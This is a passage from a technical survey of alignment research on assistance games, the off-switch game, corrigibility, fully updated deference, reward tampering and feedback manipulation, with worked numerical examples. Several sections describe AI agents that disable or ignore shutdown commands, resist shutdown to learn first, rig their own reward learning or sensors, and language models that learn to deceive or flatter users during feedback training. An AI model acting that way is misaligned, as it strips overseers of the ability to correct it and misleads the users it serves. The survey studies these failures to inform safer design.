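Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person in the office-supplies game demonstrates the task as an expert would, the robot's best response is to use the two-stage method. That method is therefore right for a particular assistance game, in which no evidence can arrive once the robot has started work.

Shah and colleagues took up the general comparison in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to *AssistanceZero*, they showed that once the person's policy is fixed, finding the robot's best response is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. The robot then gets everything a POMDP planner provides, including the ability to choose what to do now in the light of what it will know later. The hallway robot can show what this adds. (The two examples that follow are illustrations and do not come from Shah and colleagues.)

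Suppose the owner will send the robot to one of ten rooms, each with one box that has a 0.2 probability of being a keepsake. A two-stage robot must finish its questions before it sets out. A question about one box has the usual penalty of 0.5 and only a one in ten chance of being about the room the robot is sent to, so its expected value is 0.1 × 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.34. The robot therefore asks nothing and later leaves the box where it is, for a reward of 0. A joint planner waits until it knows which room it is in, then asks about the box there, for an expected reward of 1.1.

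Now suppose the hallway has to be clear by noon and the owner will not be back until evening. The robot can throw the box out, for an expected reward of −0.4, or carry it to the garage, for a reward of −0.5 because of the effort. A two-stage robot compares these expected rewards and throws the box out. A joint planner includes the evening in its calculation. If the box is in the garage, the owner can say what it is, and acting on her answer is worth 1.6, so storing the box is worth 1.1 in total. Running both stages again in the evening would not help the two-stage robot, because it has already thrown the box out, which destroys a keepsake one time in five.

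The joint planner needs much more computation because it has all the difficulties of the 2016 ethical POMDP, while a two-stage robot only has to solve an ordinary MDP once it has inferred the rewards. The extra computation is unnecessary when no more evidence will come, or when the robot can easily undo any mistake. It is most useful when actions are irreversible and the person will still be available to comment on them.

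### The off switch as a source of evidence

An owner can also give feedback by switching the robot off, which an ordinary agent has a reason to prevent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot that is unsure of its owner's wishes would not disable the switch.

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets it go ahead when the action is worth U. The robot's gain from waiting is

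Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The last term is the best the robot can do without her. If she is rational, she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, and Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible. Her decision gives the robot the same information as asking her, without a penalty, whether the action is a good idea, so Δ is again the value of information. For the robot that gives the box a 0.2 probability of being a keepsake, Δ is 1.6, the same as the gain from asking her about the box directly.

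The next table applies the formula to the box, for robots with different beliefs. The last column shows how likely the person must be to decide correctly for waiting to be the best choice, assuming that this probability is the same in every case.

| Robot's probability of a keepsake | Best reward without waiting | Gain from waiting for a perfect judge | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 56% |
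| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 1.988 | 0.01 | 99.5% |

As the robot becomes surer that the box is clutter, it gains less from waiting and tolerates fewer mistakes from the person. Once it is certain, it gains nothing from waiting even for a perfect judge, and it will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same for any robot that is certain of the person's preferences. They consider this right in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it knows its job and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

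People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the paper models a person who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 2, the owner wrongly stops the robot from discarding clutter 27% of the time but lets it discard a keepsake less than 1% of the time. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to an item being a keepsake, waiting has an expected utility of 1.31 and acting 0.8, so it waits. At a probability of 0.01, waiting has an expected utility of 1.45 and acting 1.88, so it acts without waiting for her.

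When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain takes a simple form:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π′ is how steeply her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because she responds to the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. With a rational person and μ = 1, the net gain is 0.004 if σ is 0.5, 0.08 if σ is 1, and 0.40 if σ is 2.

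If designers make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, it will defer when it should act and misjudge which plan to propose. In the paper's simulations, the value of the game falls as designers inflate σ beyond that level, and it falls more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the robot's model of why people press switches. If it treats the person's choice as random and unrelated to U, it never strictly prefers to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents a later version in which the robot estimates the person's utilities from a signal she sends about her preferences. Again, a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch, and a robot facing a less than rational person leaves it alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities. The analysis assumes that both players know the prior,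 which is unlikely in practice, as the paper acknowledges.

### When the robot's model is wrong

People want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong with the robot, and the fault may be in the robot's model of its owner. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives small examples in which the robot reasons correctly from faulty assumptions.

In his first example, the parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50, and the alternative is always worth 1. The person knows θ and recommends an action. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends and whatever it infers about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and these cases, each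 worth −50, contribute −2.5 to the average. With a 10% chance of the error, the best average the pair can achieve is −1.05, compared with 1.5 without it.

Carey then adds a shutdown action worth 0, which the person can recommend after the robot has started on the risky path. The faulty robot has no reason to take it, because its model rules out any value below 2 for carrying on, and an instruction to stop cannot change that.

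He says that, with a small modification, a wrong prior would produce the same failures, as the box example shows. Suppose the true probability of a keepsake is 0.2, but the designers have set the robot's prior to 0.001, and the robot correctly believes that the owner's judgement is right 99% of the time. According to the table, she would have to be right 99.5% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile, so the robot throws the box out without waiting. If she shouts "stop" anyway, Bayes's rule raises the robot's probability of a keepsake only to about 0.09. The robot still expects a reward of 0.92 from throwing the box out, against 0 from leaving it, so it carries on. Under the true probability, its expected reward is −0.4, compared with about 1.56 if it had waited for her decision.

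This is consistent with the theorems about the off-switch game, which assume that the robot has the correct posterior over θ. Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for the cases in which that assumption fails. He compares several ways of making the robot obey. If the designers hard-code shutdown on command, the person has a strategy that earns 0.9 on average, but a faulty robot will avoid the place where she would give the command if it can. If they reward the robot heavily for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly and earns nothing for her. He also tries a simple version of Armstrong's indifference method, which works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, as it might if the robot could reuse the button's parts. He prefers a system whose obedience depends on one small module that engineers can verify, rather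 than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

Milli and colleagues had suggested a partial remedy, in which the robot follows orders for a set number of steps and then checks whether its model predicts those orders. This could expose the sign error, because the person's orders would keep contradicting the robot's estimate of what she wants. Carey replies that checking for some kinds of error leaves the robot unresponsive to the others.

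*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement about robots that ignore mistaken shutdown commands. Milli and colleagues consider this behaviour a feature, while Carey considers it a bug. The toddler example supports Milli and colleagues, and the sign error supports Carey. The robot's calculation looks much the same in both cases, since it is confident of its goal and doubts the judgement of the person at the switch. Only someone outside the robot can tell whether that confidence is justified. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) addresses this by defining the required behaviour for a given set of circumstances, since people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations. Designers can then make an exception for the toddler, but they must specify in advance which circumstances count.

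*Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should. The agent's observations must determine the value of the hidden parameter, the agent must be able to shut itself down, the person must never request shutdown unnecessarily, and the agent must know everything the person has observed apart from that parameter. When all four conditions hold, the agent has little left to learn from the person, so the guarantee applies in the situations where a shutdown command is least needed.

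### Agents that have learned all they can

Another objection applies even if the robot reasons without mistakes. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Suppose the owner is right 90% of the time, so that waiting for her decision is worth 1.24 when the probability of a keepsake is 0.2. If the robot can settle the question by reading her letters, then reading them and deciding alone is worth 1.5, after a penalty of 0.1 for reading, so the robot will stop her from switching it off until it has finished.

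Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, turns this into a general argument. An AI thinks three utility functions are equally likely to be the right one and believes that people know which it is. It begins to optimise the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. If the AI's best compromise would score 0.5 under either of them, and people left to themselves would score 0.7 under the true one, the AI does better by shutting down.

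But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is the true one, and then optimise that function. If this would score 0.95, the AI resists the programmers in order to pursue the goal they want it to have. An AI that can foresee what it will eventually learn has this motive from the start. The designers cannot remove this motive by making the AI believe that it will never learn the true function. The AI would defer to people only because it thinks their behaviour follows that function, and if it does, the AI can learn the function by watching them. Uncertainty that no observation can reduce has no effect either, because the AI maximises the average of the remaining candidates, as Ramachandran and Amir's result implies.

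Whether this matters depends on what the AI ends up believing. One reply is that an agent has no need to defer if it has correctly learned what people want and knows when they are mistaken, so no rational agent could satisfy the objection. The Arbital article accepts a version of this reply. Designers could let the AI learn and act freely if they could write a prior that reliably led to the right values, but according to the article, nobody knows how to write one. An AI whose evidence leads it to the wrong values will be as hard to correct as one that started with them, and it will also resist attempts to change its prior.

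Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and willing to learn more about it, but it is certain that it should make paperclips. This is the sign error on a larger scale. People can correct the AI only on matters its designers left it uncertain about.

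The argument is strongest against relying on uncertainty as a permanent safeguard, but the uncertainty is still useful. A robot that cannot read the letters, or would learn from them no more easily than from its owner, still does best by waiting for her. How long this remains true depends on how quickly the robot can learn without her help and how often she makes mistakes. Designers who use this period to test the robot's model benefit from the design, as long as they do not expect the robot to keep deferring afterwards.

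### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, nearly all the examples in this field were small. *AssistanceZero* describes earlier assistance games as having fewer than 20 possible goals. In its own game, set in a version of Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out a foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know a great deal more to help with decorations.

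The researchers first fixed a model of the person, so that training the assistant meant solving the POMDP that Shah and colleagues had identified. They tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The assistant built almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to keep still. After several adjustments, it built about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

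The AssistanceZero paper concludes that PPO was struggling to learn both what the person wanted and what to do about it from a noisy reward. Its algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action separately. A search procedure then tries out sequences of actions in simulation. At each step it samples a likely move by the person, updates the predicted plan in response, and averages the reward over the possible plans. The algorithm still solves the joint problem, since its search takes account of what the person's future actions will reveal. But it learns about the goal and about how to act from separate training signals. The 2016 planners did not need this kind of separation because their designers gave them the model.

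With the same model of a person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. The pair completed 80% of the plan, compared with 71% for the person alone. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the network's first choice of action.

An assistant trained with a simulated person may not suit a real one. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour with the recordings. Two models that assumed people maximise reward built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise used imitation to propose actions and search to choose among them. This is evidence against the early theory's assumption that people act near-optimally,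 at least in a task of this size.

They then compared the assistant with one trained by imitating a human expert, which corresponds to an early stage in training a chatbot. With the improved model of a person, the imitation assistant reduced the person's actions from 245 to 241, and AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. In a further study, real players each built the same house repeatedly. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant's at 1.7, and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

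The comparison does not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the researchers thought would be hard to apply here because a judge could not easily say whether a step left was better than a step up. The assistant is uncertain only about which house the player wants. The prior comes from a collection of houses and the reward function is correct by construction, so the study cannot test Carey's objection, though it is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at scale.

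*AssistanceZero* also outlines how to train a language model in this way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written task description that the simulated user can see but the assistant cannot. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and fooling the user would not help it, because the judge would be given the real task. But the outline replaces Minecraft's known reward with a judge's opinion, so a consistent mistake by the judge would have the same effect as an error in the reward function.

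Theoretical work has also moved from single games to repeated ones. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies repeated interactions in which a person observes a hidden state of the world and an assistant observes only what she does. The paper defines "assistance regret" as the gap between the reward the pair receives and the reward the best joint policies would have received in hindsight. It presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

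## Agents whose actions change what they learn about values

In an assistance game, the robot's actions cannot change what the person wants. Many practical systems lack this fixed target because their designers define the reward as whatever feedback a person gives. An agent in such a system can increase its reward either by doing better work or by getting more convenient feedback. Armstrong and colleagues worked out when an agent gains by steering its own learning in this way.

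### Two conditions on a learning process

Suppose an agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. The full record of actions and observations is a history h. A learning process ρ assigns each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) based on the history. The agent also has a prior ξ over environments, where an environment μ specifies how the world would respond to any sequence of actions.

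The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η derives the probabilities of the reward functions from the environment alone, and ρ only estimates the result:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ), summed over all environments μ

The agent's actions do not appear in P(R | η, μ).

For the weaker condition, let e(h) be the average reward function after history h, with each candidate weighted by its probability. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the agent's history, the expected value of e(h) is the same under every policy, and riggable otherwise. Unriggability resembles conservation of expected ethics, but it constrains the average reward function instead of each candidate's probability.

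Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and the answer becomes its reward function. Banking is easier to succeed in, so in the simplest version the banker function awards 10 and the doctor function awards 1, whatever the child does. The same rule for learning can meet different conditions, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

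| What the child believes | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

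In the second row, no rule η can reproduce what the child learns. In one environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father would say, so η must make banking correct in this environment. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, so η must also make medicine correct there.

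### How the conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable, because the environment determines the reward function and, under Bayes's rule, the probability the agent assigns to each environment stays the same on average, whatever policy it follows.

The converse holds only in part. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history. An agent that maximises expected reward has the same best policies under both.

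However, the matching process may contain strange values. When the parents answer by coin flip and both would say "banker", the proof's method gives the child 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function, which penalises success as a doctor even though neither parent suggested this. If the parents would disagree, the child gets an even mixture of the two functions. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely and average out to the plain banker function, as they should.

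An agent with an unriggable learning process can also reverse its instructions. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. It does this because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The process remains unriggable because each reward function still has a probability of one half.

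### A choice that is worse under every reward function

Riggable processes have a worse problem. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child scores each plan by the reward function it will have at the end, as Armstrong's corrected rule for Cake or Death requires.

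| Plan | Reward under the banker function | Reward under the doctor function | Score under the function the child will learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The child asks the mother, although asking the father scores 1 higher under either function. The child compares 9 on the banker scale with 1 on the doctor scale, and so mistakes a change of scale for a gain.

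Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. The best policy for an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some mixture-preserving relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it. A riggable process may therefore work well with its current candidate reward functions but fail if those are replaced.

One experiment tested the problem on a small grid, where a learning agent could walk to money, a stethoscope or either parent. The money was worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each ordinary move reduced the reward by 0.1. The father stood next to the agent and the mother one square further away. The experiment compared a standard agent, which adopted the first answer it heard, with an agent whose correct reward function was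 whatever the mother would say if asked. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy, and the true rewards treat the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value it expects | True value | Value for the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
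| Four combinations, equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer from both, not known in advance | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before banking earns reward. In the second, it avoids asking a question whose answer it knows, as in the sophisticated version of Cake or Death. The third row shows that an unriggable process can still lead an agent to the wrong adviser, because the father is closer and the agent's learning rule gives his answer the same authority as the mother's.

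### How the earlier designs fare

The ethical POMDP of Abel and colleagues is uninfluenceable if no action changes the ethical part of the hidden state. That part belongs to the environment, so η can map each environment to its correct utility function, and updating by Bayes's rule meets the rest of the definition. Assistance games are uninfluenceable for the same reason. Armstrong's decision rule may or may not be uninfluenceable, depending on how designers set P(C(u) | w). A POMDP is riggable if its state changes from *undecided* to *cake* when the agent asks.

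The hallway robot example shows how much this choice matters. (The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the papers.) The box is again a keepsake with probability 0.2. The robot can ask the owner a neutral question, which she answers truthfully, or a leading one. If it asks the leading question, she always answers "clutter" when the box is clutter, and she gives the same answer three times out of four when it is a keepsake. The probability that she answers "clutter" to the leading question is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95.

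If the box's status is a fixed fact and the robot knows how she responds, the neutral question is worth 1.6 and the leading one is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.15 × 10 = 0.1, so the robot asks the neutral question. If her answer instead determines whether the box is clutter or a keepsake, the neutral question is still worth 1.6, but the leading one is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The robot then asks the leading question and throws out three quarters of the keepsakes.

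Even when the robot is learning about a fixed fact, its actions can influence what it learns if its model of her answers is wrong. A robot that thinks she answers leading questions truthfully values the leading and neutral questions equally, at 1.6, so it has no reason to prefer the neutral one. Its learning is uninfluenceable according to its own model, but its choice of question still determines what it ends up believing.

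*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains why experience will not correct this mistake. The agent never observes the true reward, so it cannot check how well people's answers track it. If designers supply an observation model that assumes people act almost rationally in pursuit of what they want, that model does not describe answers the agent has tampered with.

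An agent with a correct model still has an incentive to get more information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates a user about her preferences. The interrogation would not rig the learning, since the agent is trying to learn the truth, but the user could reasonably object to it.

### Treating reward as evidence

Reinforcement learning is convenient because a person can control the agent just by rewarding it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wanted to keep this convenience without giving the agent a reason to wirehead, or tamper with its reward sensor. Their agent uses the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function.

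Everitt and Hutter prove that if an agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function, with no other change, it values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. When the sensor reports a reward r in state s, the agent discards every utility function that does not assign r to s. All the remaining functions assign r to s, so the agent's expected utility equals the reported reward even if the agent has rigged the sensor.

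They therefore restrict the agent's actions by comparing two of its own predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r in state s. C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that assign r to s. The agent may take an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

In one chess example, an agent can stay in a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. If it loses and jams the sensor so that it always reads 1, it will conclude that losing was good, so it values this plan at 1. The plan is ruled out if the agent may only take actions that make each sensor reading as likely as its beliefs about the utility function imply. The jammed sensor is certain to read 1, but those beliefs give that reading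 a probability of only 1/3. Losing with a working sensor is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent stays in the neutral position.

Under the restriction, the agent's expected future probability for each utility function equals its present probability, which is a version of conservation of expected ethics. The value of each action is then its average utility under the agent's present beliefs. The agent still plans with the beliefs it will have later, so it has no reason to resist learning.

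In a toy experiment with 20 states and ten utility functions, the ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

The method needs the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor works properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving the agent's beliefs about utility functions from a few states that designers know to be sound, and two such states were enough in their experiment. They also assume that the agent will not damage its sensor by accident, and their theorem covers only one action followed by one reward. The restriction allows some distortions, such as jamming the sensor at 0 in the neutral position, where both utility functions predict 0.

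### Checking one source against another

Designers may not know in which states the observed reward is accurate. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an MDP in which the reward the agent observes may differ from the true reward. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

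If any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in the worst case. Every true reward function with values between 0 and 1 has a mirror image that swaps high and low rewards, and some pattern of corruption makes the two look identical. A policy that does well under one does badly under the other. Limiting the number of corrupt states does not prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states in which even a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one loses almost as much as possible. When ten states could be corrupt, its worst-case loss per step approaches 0.9, out of a maximum reward of 1.

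The agent fails because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reading from a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one gives corrupt reports. If the reports from both states give the first state's value as 0 and the second's as 1, the agent can accept those values, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second is left with three possibilities: both readings are correct, only the first is false, or only the second is false.

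If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the reward of any state that it can observe from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the correct reports are always in the majority. People's actions, stories about how people live, and careful human evaluations could all supply such reports.

The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report describes. This assumption fits a faulty sensor, but not a prejudice that every storyteller shares or a person who misjudges the same situation whenever it comes up. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors probably need different assumptions. The limit q must also hold whatever the agent does, because an agent that could corrupt a majority of its sources could make the vote give the wrong answer.

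### What a person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer another repair, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with a reward function written on paper and sealed in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written there an hour ago cannot affect it, but one told to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour can write its own. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a message, because the message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have held.

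To apply this generally, designers choose a default policy π. In each environment, the correct reward function is the one that the original learning process would have produced if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ), summed over all histories h

The comparison agent on the grid worked this way. Its default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted even when the agent went somewhere else.

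Everitt and colleagues (2019) compare this method with others in a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks until the agent visits her and she corrects the function. The agent can also change the reward settings itself. An ordinary reward maximiser changes them so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both. An agent that treats the user's wishes as a fixed unknown visits her to find out what she wants. The counterfactual agent predicts that she would have corrected the reward function if it had followed a default policy of visiting her, so it collects diamonds.

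The counterfactual method doesn't require designers to specify how answers relate to true preferences. The agent can learn how people respond, as long as the same causes operate in the real and imagined situations. Everitt and colleagues add that the default policy should have as little influence as possible, and that the calculation can require a lot of computation. Armstrong and colleagues point out that designers would have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable.

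Another problem is that the method excludes helpful influence along with manipulation. Suppose the robot finds old letters in the box and shows them to the owner, who had forgotten them and now wants to keep the box. Under the counterfactual standard the box is still clutter, because that is what she would have called it without the robot.

### Models that shift their own feedback

The agents in these proofs plan perfectly and know how their learning works. Experiments with language models show that training can produce similar effects without either ability.

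Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model's advice affected its later ratings. The model learned to omit the drawbacks, and far more users tried the harmful activity. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it clearly shows a policy changing the feedback used to score it.

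In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and behaved properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering by a second model helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language often failed to detect the problem.

A model can also influence its training through the examples that people compare. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a model whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. A second language model ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Only the preferred answer had the keyword in 41.21% of the comparisons, and only the rejected answer had it in 0.12%. With human judges, the figures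 were 36.05% and 1.31%.

The rankings recorded which answer was better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the keyword as well as quality. Further training with either of two standard methods raised the share of the model's answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers, without retraining, raised it from 20% to 60%. The increase disappeared when the keyword was no longer correlated with better answers.

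Hahm and colleagues built the starting bias themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often such biases arise naturally. But it shows that inferring a reward function before optimising it doesn't protect against them if the policy supplies the evidence. The correlation in the model's answers was enough to produce the effect without any planning.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a language model on the emotional reactions of simulated users. They varied the users rather than the model, with between none and half of the users privately wanting to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using the forum's verdicts as the standard.

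For every ten percentage points added to the share of validation-seekers in training, the model endorsed at-fault posters three to four points more often. It still distinguished them from blameless posters as well as before, but it endorsed both groups more often. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked for honesty, only slightly less than the 13 points when they made no request. With no validation-seekers, the model stayed close to its original rate of 34%.

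This result fits the mathematics of the average reward function, because a policy that cannot tell users apart does best by serving the average user. When users' goals were stated during training, the model instead endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. The experimenters fixed what each user wanted, so the model did not change anyone's preferences. The problem was that the reward measured satisfaction, and false reassurance satisfied some users.

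Simulated users may exaggerate such effects. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training with real and simulated users, found that the simulated users were more sycophantic, less natural and more like one another than real people are. But personalised training also made models more sycophantic, and preference judgements favoured the change.

### When the preferences themselves change

The formal repairs all assume some standard that the agent cannot change, but the agent may be able to change real preferences. Suppose the robot gradually persuades the owner that sentimental objects are a burden, then throws out a keepsake. This is worth −10 by her earlier preferences and 2 by her later ones. A POMDP can represent both attitudes as possible states of the owner, but its designers still have to decide which one to use when scoring the action.

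*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP to such cases by allowing the person's reward function to change over time, partly in response to the AI. It compares eight ways of defining what the AI should optimise. Each definition either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be practical.

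## Inferring rewards first and optimising afterwards

One advantage of the two-stage method is that the agent cannot steer what it learns about values, because the learning ends before it acts. The method is also convenient, since the second stage can use any ordinary planner or learning algorithm. Its main weakness is that the first stage often passes on a single reward function even when the evidence fits many.

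### What behaviour can reveal

Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous, because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. A computer can find this function efficiently, but the rule only selects among reward functions that all fit the behaviour, and it provides no evidence that the selected one resembles the person's values.

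In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), the learner can perform well without identifying the true reward function. Suppose a robot learns to tidy a house by watching its owner, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as clutter removed and keepsakes lost. Let μ(π) be the vector of discounted feature totals under policy π, and let w be the unknown weights. The return is w · μ(π). If the robot's totals lie within a distance ε of the owner's, and w has length at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε. A robot that removes as much clutter and loses as few keepsakes as its owner therefore does about as well as she does, whatever weights she gives the two.

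The algorithm produces several candidate weight vectors. The designers pick one after inspecting the resulting policies, as Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) explain in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. A problem arises when the robot moves to a house where it cannot match the owner's totals, because it then needs the weights to decide which shortfall matters more.

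### People who make systematic mistakes

All this assumes that the expert acts well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns her wishes into actions, including her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to work out both parts. Suppose the owner always leaves the box in the hallway. Among the explanations that fit her behaviour exactly are these:

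| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the same actions whatever she wants | 0 for everything | She has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | She never makes a mistake |
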